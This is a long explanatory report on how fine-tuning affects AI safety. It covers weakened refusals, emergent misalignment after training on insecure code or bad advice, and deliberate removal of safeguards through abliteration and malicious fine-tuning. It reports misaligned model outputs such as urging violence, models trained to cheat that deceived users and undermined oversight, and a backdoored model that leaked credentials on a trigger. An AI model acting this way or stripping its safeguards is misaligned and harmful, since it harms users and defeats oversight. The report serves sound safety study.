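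The same arithmetic can make a gradual change look sudden. A shift of 3 would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.71, and at temperature 0 the model would still refuse every time. If there is only one alternative opening, the refusals disappear once the shift passes 3.9, where the probability falls below one half. A test at temperature 0 could therefore show no change for most of a training run and then a sudden drop in refusals.

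Fine-tuning on very short answers or lists also weakens refusals, which supports this explanation, since both mostly teach a model to begin with content. Guo and colleagues tested it more directly by making fine-tuned models start their answers with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights. This cut the harmful compliance rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with the larger set of extra safety training data, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one with the smaller set. Because the second model still often complied after beginning with an apology, its refusals must have depended on more than the opening words.

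### A refusal signal that fine-tuning overrides

Other researchers have looked for refusals in the model's internal state. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that refusal depends on a single direction in this space. If the point lies far enough along that direction, the model refuses. Guo and colleagues group this paper with others that find safety behaviour concentrated in very few neurons, layers and directions.

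Fine-tuning could weaken such a signal, or it could leave the signal in place and strengthen a competing one. Guo and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. They converted the internal state at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, a technique called the logit lens, and calculated the margin

m = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

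This margin corresponds to the log-odds between the two leading tokens in the example above. In a Llama model with extra safety training, the margin was positive near the final layer, so refusal scored higher than compliance. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin never became positive. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that take audio input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but the models could still detect harmful requests.

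Guo and colleagues also copied the safe model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. This result is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token. Copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

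The superficial safety alignment hypothesis, a broader version of the same idea, is that safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place and adds a fairly thin layer of behaviour that determines whether it answers or refuses. Qi and colleagues had already suspected in 2023 that safety training makes only surface-level changes, because five training steps on harmful examples removed many of Llama 2's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists related explanations. One is that safety depends on a small share of the weights. Another, called elasticity, is that pre-training uses so much more data than safety training that further training quickly pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

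How quickly refusals return also supports the hypothesis. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring its rate of compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. That would be surprising if the model had lost its ability to recognise harmful requests. But a model that refused everything would also score 0%, and they checked the model's abilities afterwards with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which may not reveal new refusals of harmless requests. The hypothesis is also too vague to predict how much a particular dataset will weaken refusals.

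### How training on an unrelated task reaches the refusals

Training on an unrelated task affects refusals, which is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few directions among billions of weights. A random update to 8 billion weights would put only about a hundred-millionth of its squared length into any given set of 100 directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the gradient changes during training.

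For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's safe answers react to movement in each direction. This loss is separate from the fine-tuning loss. The argument depends on three conditions:

- F has a few directions with high values, so moving along them damages safety quickly, while most other directions hardly matter.
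- At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient points almost entirely away from these sensitive directions.
- As the weights change, the gradient turns towards them.

The simple account of forgetting given earlier considered a single step, with the gradient fixed. Springer and colleagues follow the path further. If g is the gradient at the start and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, then after a short training time t the weights have changed by approximately

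Δθ ≈ −t · g + (t²/2) · H g

The first term barely touches the sensitive directions, because of the second condition. The second term can move the weights along them, and it grows with t². Since the loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, it grows at least in proportion to

λ · γ² · t⁴

where λ is the sensitivity of those directions and γ measures how strongly the gradient turns towards them. Under these conditions, training twice as long would cause about sixteen times as much damage early in the run.

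A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let x be a weight the task needs and y a weight that refusals depend on, both starting at zero, and let the task loss be −x − 0.1xy. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and gives no warning that y will change later. Once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the task loss, so training increases y too. After time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². If safety falls by 50y², the drop is about 0.125 at t = 1, 2 at t = 2 and 10 at t = 3.

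Springer and colleagues tested parts of this theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B and confirmed that F is concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and measured how far each run moved the weights along those directions. When they updated all the weights, more movement generally went with more harmful answers, but one set of 100 Alpaca examples did much more damage than expected from the movement they measured. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship.

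Springer and colleagues did not measure how strongly the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size. Their experiments therefore did not directly test the fourth-power law, which is a mathematical result that applies early in training if the three conditions hold. The main proof also assumes that the starting model already gives ideal safe answers, although they say a weaker assumption is enough. Their claim that the damage is inevitable depends on the same conditions.

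A result from He and colleagues fits the theory. At the start of training, the gradient from random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from the gradient from harmful data, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04, so the first small step should have made harmful answers slightly less likely. Yet after 25 steps, the model complied with 13% of harmful requests, which the starting gradient had predicted poorly.

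Zhang and colleagues agree that the gradients that matter for safety lie in few directions, but in their tests, gradients from mathematics and coding tasks often directly opposed those. This can weaken safety from the first training step, even if the gradient doesn't change direction. Guo and colleagues found that the sensitive directions themselves change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of one part of Llama's final layer had increased 11-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

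Both kinds of damage may occur, depending on the task and the model. If the conflict is direct, a developer who tests refusals early in a training run should see them start to weaken. If the gradient starts to conflict with refusals only later, an early test could show no change, and the developer would need to repeat the test throughout the run and again on the finished model.

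## Narrow training that changes a model's general character

Training a model to sound warm also made it less accurate, and other narrow training can affect a model's behaviour much more broadly. A fine-tuned model can still refuse nearly everything it refused before, yet start giving harmful answers to harmless questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when training on one narrow task leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour outside that task.

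### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user. When they then asked the model about other subjects, its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, a suggestion to use violence to make quick money and a call for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

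The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate, though it isn't a rate for everyday use, since few customers ask a support assistant questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

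As a control, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, and these models did not become misaligned in this way. Nadaf (2026) describes a second control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The training answers had the same flaws, but the requests presented the code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and what the code implied about its author's intentions seems to matter.

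Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and also tested its refusals. The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Finishing neutral sentences acceptably | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
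| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |

The refusal rate barely changed, so a company that tested only refusals would have found almost nothing wrong. On truthfulness, the model trained on insecure code scored 12 points lower than the original GPT-4o. It scored 19.5 points lower than the model trained on secure code, partly because that model had improved on the original.

The damage also varied by question. When asked what it wished for, the model trained on insecure code scored 65.9% for alignment, compared with 98.0% for the one trained on secure code. When a user complained about her husband, the two models scored 91.4% and 93.5%.

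### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein then ran the largest replication so far, with 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters and over a million answers in total. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, using LoRA and about 5,400 examples. They repeated this with a second random seed for all but one model. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. When completing "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described shooting the person.

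The measure of emergent misalignment was the gap

Δ = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code)

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a statistically significant gap with both seeds. Three others had a significant gap with one seed. Larger models tended to have larger gaps (r = 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o). This correlation is fragile because it relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the largest gaps, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for it.

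Smaller models can still become misaligned, because bad advice is a stronger trigger than bad code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned by this measure. Some of the test sentences concern human safety, so part of the increase may be the trained behaviour itself. But Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data.

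In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than a dataset of insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

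A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so emergent misalignment can't be only the loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived users and undermined oversight more often.

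### Stopping early and training more gently

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and looked for the latest one with no significant gap. They measured how much of the task the model had learned by then as

(starting security − current security) / (starting security − final security)

The task is to write insecure code, so a model's security score falls as it learns. If the starting model's code scores 90 and the fully trained model's scores 30, a saved copy that scores 34 has learned 93% of the task, because its score has fallen 56 of the 60 points. The table covers the seven runs that ended in misalignment.

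| Model and run | Final gap (points out of 10) | Last safe step, of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |

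In five of the seven runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while preserving at least 90% of what the model learned about the task, with an average of 93%. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed only a fifth of the training to reach this point, and the remaining steps made it misaligned while barely improving its performance on the task.

However, "safe" here means only that the gap was not statistically significant. The first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 points but counted as unaffected because its scores varied so much, while a gap of 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-Base counted as misalignment. A copy that passed the test could therefore still be noticeably worse than its secure-code counterpart.

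OpenAI's service doesn't give customers the intermediate copies that this method needs, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might do better.

Early stopping worked much less well with medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the improvement in training loss, and the researchers could never avoid it while keeping 90% of that improvement. Loss of truthfulness was easier to avoid, as four of the six cases had a safe stopping point.

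Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found something similar with risky financial advice. As Qwen2.5-32B's loss on the training data fell, its answers to other questions generally became more harmful. The team varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, but no schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower loss. Overtraining thus describes the insecure code results well, but the misalignment caused by bad advice seems much harder to separate from learning the task.

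Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Under several system prompts that told it to be evil, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained copy (52 to 53%) and far more often than the secure-code copy (21 to 27%). The effect was weaker in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45% of the time under one such prompt, closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained copy (74%).

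### A character already in the model

The leading explanation is that the model learned many kinds of characters from its pre-training text, including villains, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them. A careless or malicious character would write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The same character would also give bad advice on other subjects, even though the fine-tuning was not intended to teach that.

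Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal state into features, each with its own direction. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then tested the features that had grown most by adding them to the internal state directly:

h_new = h + c · d

Here h is the internal state at one layer, d is the feature's direction and c sets the strength. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

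The feature with the greatest influence on misalignment responded to speech by morally questionable characters in web text and to role-play prompts meant to get around refusals. The researchers called it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. The misaligned reasoning models sometimes named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

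In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. To see where the features might come from, they searched a million web documents for related text and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the character exists before fine-tuning begins. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference between the model's two internal states reflected only the description. He repeated this in four unrelated fields, and the main directions of difference overlapped between fields 657 times as much as random directions would.

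He then removed these directions from the internal state throughout fine-tuning:

h_new = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, so the formula subtracts whatever part of h lies along them. Removing these directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions in U to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

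This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it is less clear what they represent. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked that learning as well as its generalisation. The original control with educational code also did not work on this smaller model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in the direction of the first training step, where it was small.

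### A broad change that is easier to learn

A second explanation is that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject, which Zhang and colleagues support by citing a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues. To write bad code and still behave well elsewhere, a model has to learn both the bad behaviour and when not to apply it.

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose training can adjust two settings: g makes answers worse on every subject, and c makes only the code worse. The code's security falls by a·g + b·c. A small training step moves each setting in proportion to its effect on the code, so the share of the change that comes through the general setting is

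a² / (a² + b²)

If the general setting has three times as much effect (a = 3, b = 1), it accounts for 90% of the change. The training file contains only code, so the loss doesn't penalize the model for getting worse on other subjects.

This fits well with the persona explanation. The general setting could be a character that the model has already learned from stories and web text and that has a large effect. Under the simplified model, adding good answers on other subjects to the training file could help prevent the general change, because the loss would then penalise it. But such answers can't help much if the bad behaviour and the unwanted behaviour are nearly the same, as they may be with medical advice.

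One of Nadaf's results favours the idea that a model infers a character from its training data. When he spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, the model became more misaligned than the combined effects of training on each field could explain. Someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than someone who gives bad advice about only one of them.

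### Answer length and other artefacts

Some striking claims about emergent misalignment may depend on accidental features of the data. Wang and colleagues reported that a misaligned GPT-4o recovered almost completely after training on about 120 examples of secure code, and nearly as well after training on correct health advice. This suggests that the misalignment was shallow and easy to reverse.

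Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested recovery from misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first the results looked even better than OpenAI's. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in the LoRA weights to the start of misalignment, but here the turn appeared only in the first round of training and did not match the rise in misaligned answers. The team did reproduce the misalignment, so their results cast more doubt on the rapid recovery than on the problem itself. They tested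 only one model, and length may matter less in OpenAI's repair with secure code, where the good and bad answers were both code written for the same kind of request.

### One label for several behaviours

Even studies that ask the same questions usually report only how many answers a judge considered misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The benchmark leaves out items on the subject each model was fine-tuned on, so a model trained on insecure code doesn't get a worse score for writing malware.

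The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Models with almost the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions often had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. One company might therefore need to watch for deception and another for dangerous advice, even if their models had the same overall misalignment score.

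Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had seen signs of this. Their models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual mistakes, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual mistakes.

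EMERGE can't fully separate these changes from lost refusals. For four of the behaviours, including dangerous content and weapons, refusing counts as good behaviour, so a model could score worse merely because it refuses less. To help readers spot this, the benchmark reports refusals and general ability alongside the eight scores. The controls trained on good answers also showed almost no misalignment. But the team trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein had found three models whose result depended on the random seed.

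### Inoculation prompting

A developer can sometimes prevent the broad change by asking for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the system prompt of every training example. They left the requests and answers unchanged, and removed the sentence when they tested the model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

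The added sentence changes what the training has to teach. Training now minimises

−log p(y | s, x)

where s is the added instruction, x the request and y the flawed answer. In deployment, the model answers from x without s. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, as the comparison of forgetting explained. Suppose a token in the flawed answer has a probability of 0.05 normally and 0.60 when the prompt asks for malice. The first push then falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The prompt already accounts for much of the bad behaviour, so the model needs less of a change in its general character.

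Simpler experiments show how selective the method can be. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals. The instruction has to describe the unwanted trait. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but an almost identical prompt that didn't mention them failed.

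Inoculation may also explain why Betley and colleagues' educational control prevented misalignment. In that control, the user asks for flawed code for a security course, which gives the model an innocent reason to include the flaws. The added system prompt works similarly by giving the model a reason for malice.

Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. Inoculated models still wrote insecure code, which was the intended narrow lesson, and some system prompts, including "You write secure code", brought back the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues call this surprising. It is a problem for coding assistants, because an operator might well use that instruction. The inoculated models resemble Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, except that nobody chose the prompts that trigger the behaviour.

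Inoculation can also interfere with learning that the developer wants. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish weakened the learning of capitals, and the team could not explain why. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, though they cite related work that found a similar method useful in reinforcement learning. Inoculation also requires the developer to know what is wrong with the data. Removing the flawed examples is usually better, but inoculation makes more sense when they also teach something the developer needs.

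### What this means for an ordinary fine-tuning job

Training a model on correct answers to an ordinary task probably carries a low risk of emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight original questions 0.2% of the time after training on secure code, compared with 7.5% after training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment after training on good code or good advice.

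The risk isn't zero, and the usual way of measuring it can understate the total harm, which matters to a company whatever the cause. To isolate the effect of flaws in insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein subtract any harm caused by fine-tuning on secure code. But their copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code finished 22% of the test sentences in a misaligned way without any hostile prompt.

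Harmless data also caused broad misalignment in two other experiments. Zhang and colleagues found some in models trained on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Tan and colleagues found it in models trained on answers that expressed unusual tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not in models trained on popular tastes. They suggest that the model treated the unusual answers as a sign of bad intent.

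The risk is higher when a training file contains many wrong or careless answers, as an unchecked archive of old support conversations might. In OpenAI's experiments with mixtures of good and bad data, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, since other researchers have altered models with much smaller shares of bad data.

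Checking a sample of the training answers for errors is therefore the most useful precaution, and it takes little work for a file of a few thousand examples. Stopping training when performance on the task levels off is also sensible, though it protects less well when the data itself is harmful.

The company should test the finished model with open questions unrelated to its task, because a refusal test may miss misalignment. The pass@k formula gives the number of answers needed, if a misaligned answer is counted as a solved problem. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned, 50 independent answers give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 1% are misaligned, the same chance requires about 300. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be alike, so 300 answers to 100 questions are more informative than 300 answers to eight. The company should also run the questions through the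 starting model for comparison. It should test both models with no system prompt and with the one it plans to use, since a harmless-looking instruction can bring out misalignment that is otherwise absent.

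## Deliberate removal of safeguards

Someone who alters a model with bad intent may want to remove its refusals or add dangerous knowledge or skills. Removing refusals takes few resources, and people have already published thousands of models modified this way. Adding dangerous knowledge or skills requires suitable data and expertise, and the most thorough published attempt produced limited gains.

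### Refusals and knowledge

A dangerous answer is only useful if the model agrees to give it and gets it right:

P(useful answer) = P(complies) · P(correct, if it complies)

Suppose a model complies with 2% of dangerous requests, and 30% of its answers are correct. An attacker then gets a useful answer to 0.6% of requests. If the model stops refusing, this rises fiftyfold, to 30%. To get beyond 30%, the attacker has to make the model more capable.

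Safety training seems to leave most of a model's knowledge in place, so refusals are easy to remove deliberately, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

Many "uncensored" models are made by abliteration, which directly edits the weights to suppress the internal direction that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. Abliteration involves no training on examples, so it isn't fine-tuning in the strict sense, but it also produces a model that refuses much less. It requires access to the weights, so it works on open-weight models but not on models available only through a provider's service.

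Teaching a model something dangerous is harder than removing its safeguards. The attacker needs correct examples or a reliable way to score answers, and has to know the subject well enough to tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their training material probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

Fine-tuning can still add some dangerous ability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made open-weight models more useful to an attacker for chemistry tasks.

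### Thousands of altered models

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested models whose safeguards had been removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the resulting article, reports that the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. By its creator's own count, people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and these models had been downloaded 13 million times.

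An NPR report published by WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, used a different count and found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, compared with about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research group at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those altered by other methods.

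The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, surveyed Hugging Face more broadly, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and found 12,360 pages connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models, and 8,164 held compressed copies that other people had made from them, usually so that the models would run on ordinary computers. The rest held merged models and harmful datasets. People published about 89 original altered models a month before the automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

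These copies make altered models hard to withdraw, because a site that removes the original model doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts, which had made 936 of them, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies of its models still circulate on other sites.

The number of altered models is uncertain, and the different counts can't be combined into a trend. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, almost as many as the later and wider survey by 10a Labs, but the two studies used different search methods and definitions. 10a Labs also relied on a single language model to classify the pages and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. NPR's comparison of 6,000 with 600 is better evidence of growth because it follows one kind of altered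 model on one site.

The number of models also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but much less capable than the largest open models. Some altered models also still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of harmful requests.

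### What people do with them

Most altered models run on their users' own machines, where no one else can see the requests, so researchers look for indirect evidence. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The others could have had lawful or harmful uses. Uncensored chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications.

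New applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, when altered models were becoming easier to install, and months before the automated tool appeared. Ease of use may therefore matter more than the number of models available.

The direct evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries less about the information than about enthusiastic responses to such plans, particularly when the user has few other social contacts. These accounts do not show how often altered models contribute to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will have neither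 the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

People who download altered models also take a risk. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open Qwen model. When a particular trigger appeared, the model disclosed the user's project credentials. Ordinary tests would probably miss such behaviour because the model acts normally until the trigger appears.

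### A worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

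The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They mainly compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold.

The biology training raised several scores substantially. The released model scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version remained below the expert baseline of 54% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four benchmarks and lower on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five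 points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open model.

Most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing requests and from web browsing. This supports the distinction between compliance and knowledge, since much of the gain from training was access to what the model already knew or could look up.

The cybersecurity results also support this conclusion. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Further training raised its score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which training on hacking problems did not fix.

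Repeated attempts might partly make up for those weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. An attacker searching published code for flaws can tolerate hundreds of failures, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that neither version reached the High threshold, and that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, and OpenAI released the model.

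The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was available, because the team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. It may also understate what an attacker could achieve. The training sets were fairly small, the model had only simple tools, and training on more biology text might have taught it facts that this method could not. Most of the tests measured harmless skills related to the dangerous ones and could not show whether a novice with the model would succeed at real laboratory work.

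METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations fulfilled and the sixth only partly addressed, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would place a model at the High level. Outsiders can see the test results but can't check how close the model came to that threshold. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, though it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

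### Open models in 2026

OpenAI's result is reassuring about a model from August 2025, but open models have improved since then. By the time of the study, OpenAI was treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, they could have reached a similar level of general capability before the end of 2025. A separate test would be needed to show whether they also reached it in biology.

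Developers have released open models faster than they have published worst-case tests of them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Meta did report some safety tests for Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion weights released in August 2026. Its model card, republished by the software company Unsloth in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". The card describes no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version, and Meta inferred the cybersecurity rating from a stronger model's results.

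Meta's argument rests largely on comparison. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on VCT, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, while Kimi K3, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 48.0%. This suggests that Muse Glimmer adds little to what an attacker can already download. The comparison doesn't show how dangerous Kimi K3 would be after the kind of training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

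Such comparisons can also let risk accumulate. If each new open model scores three points higher on a dangerous skill than the best one before it, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the best score is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

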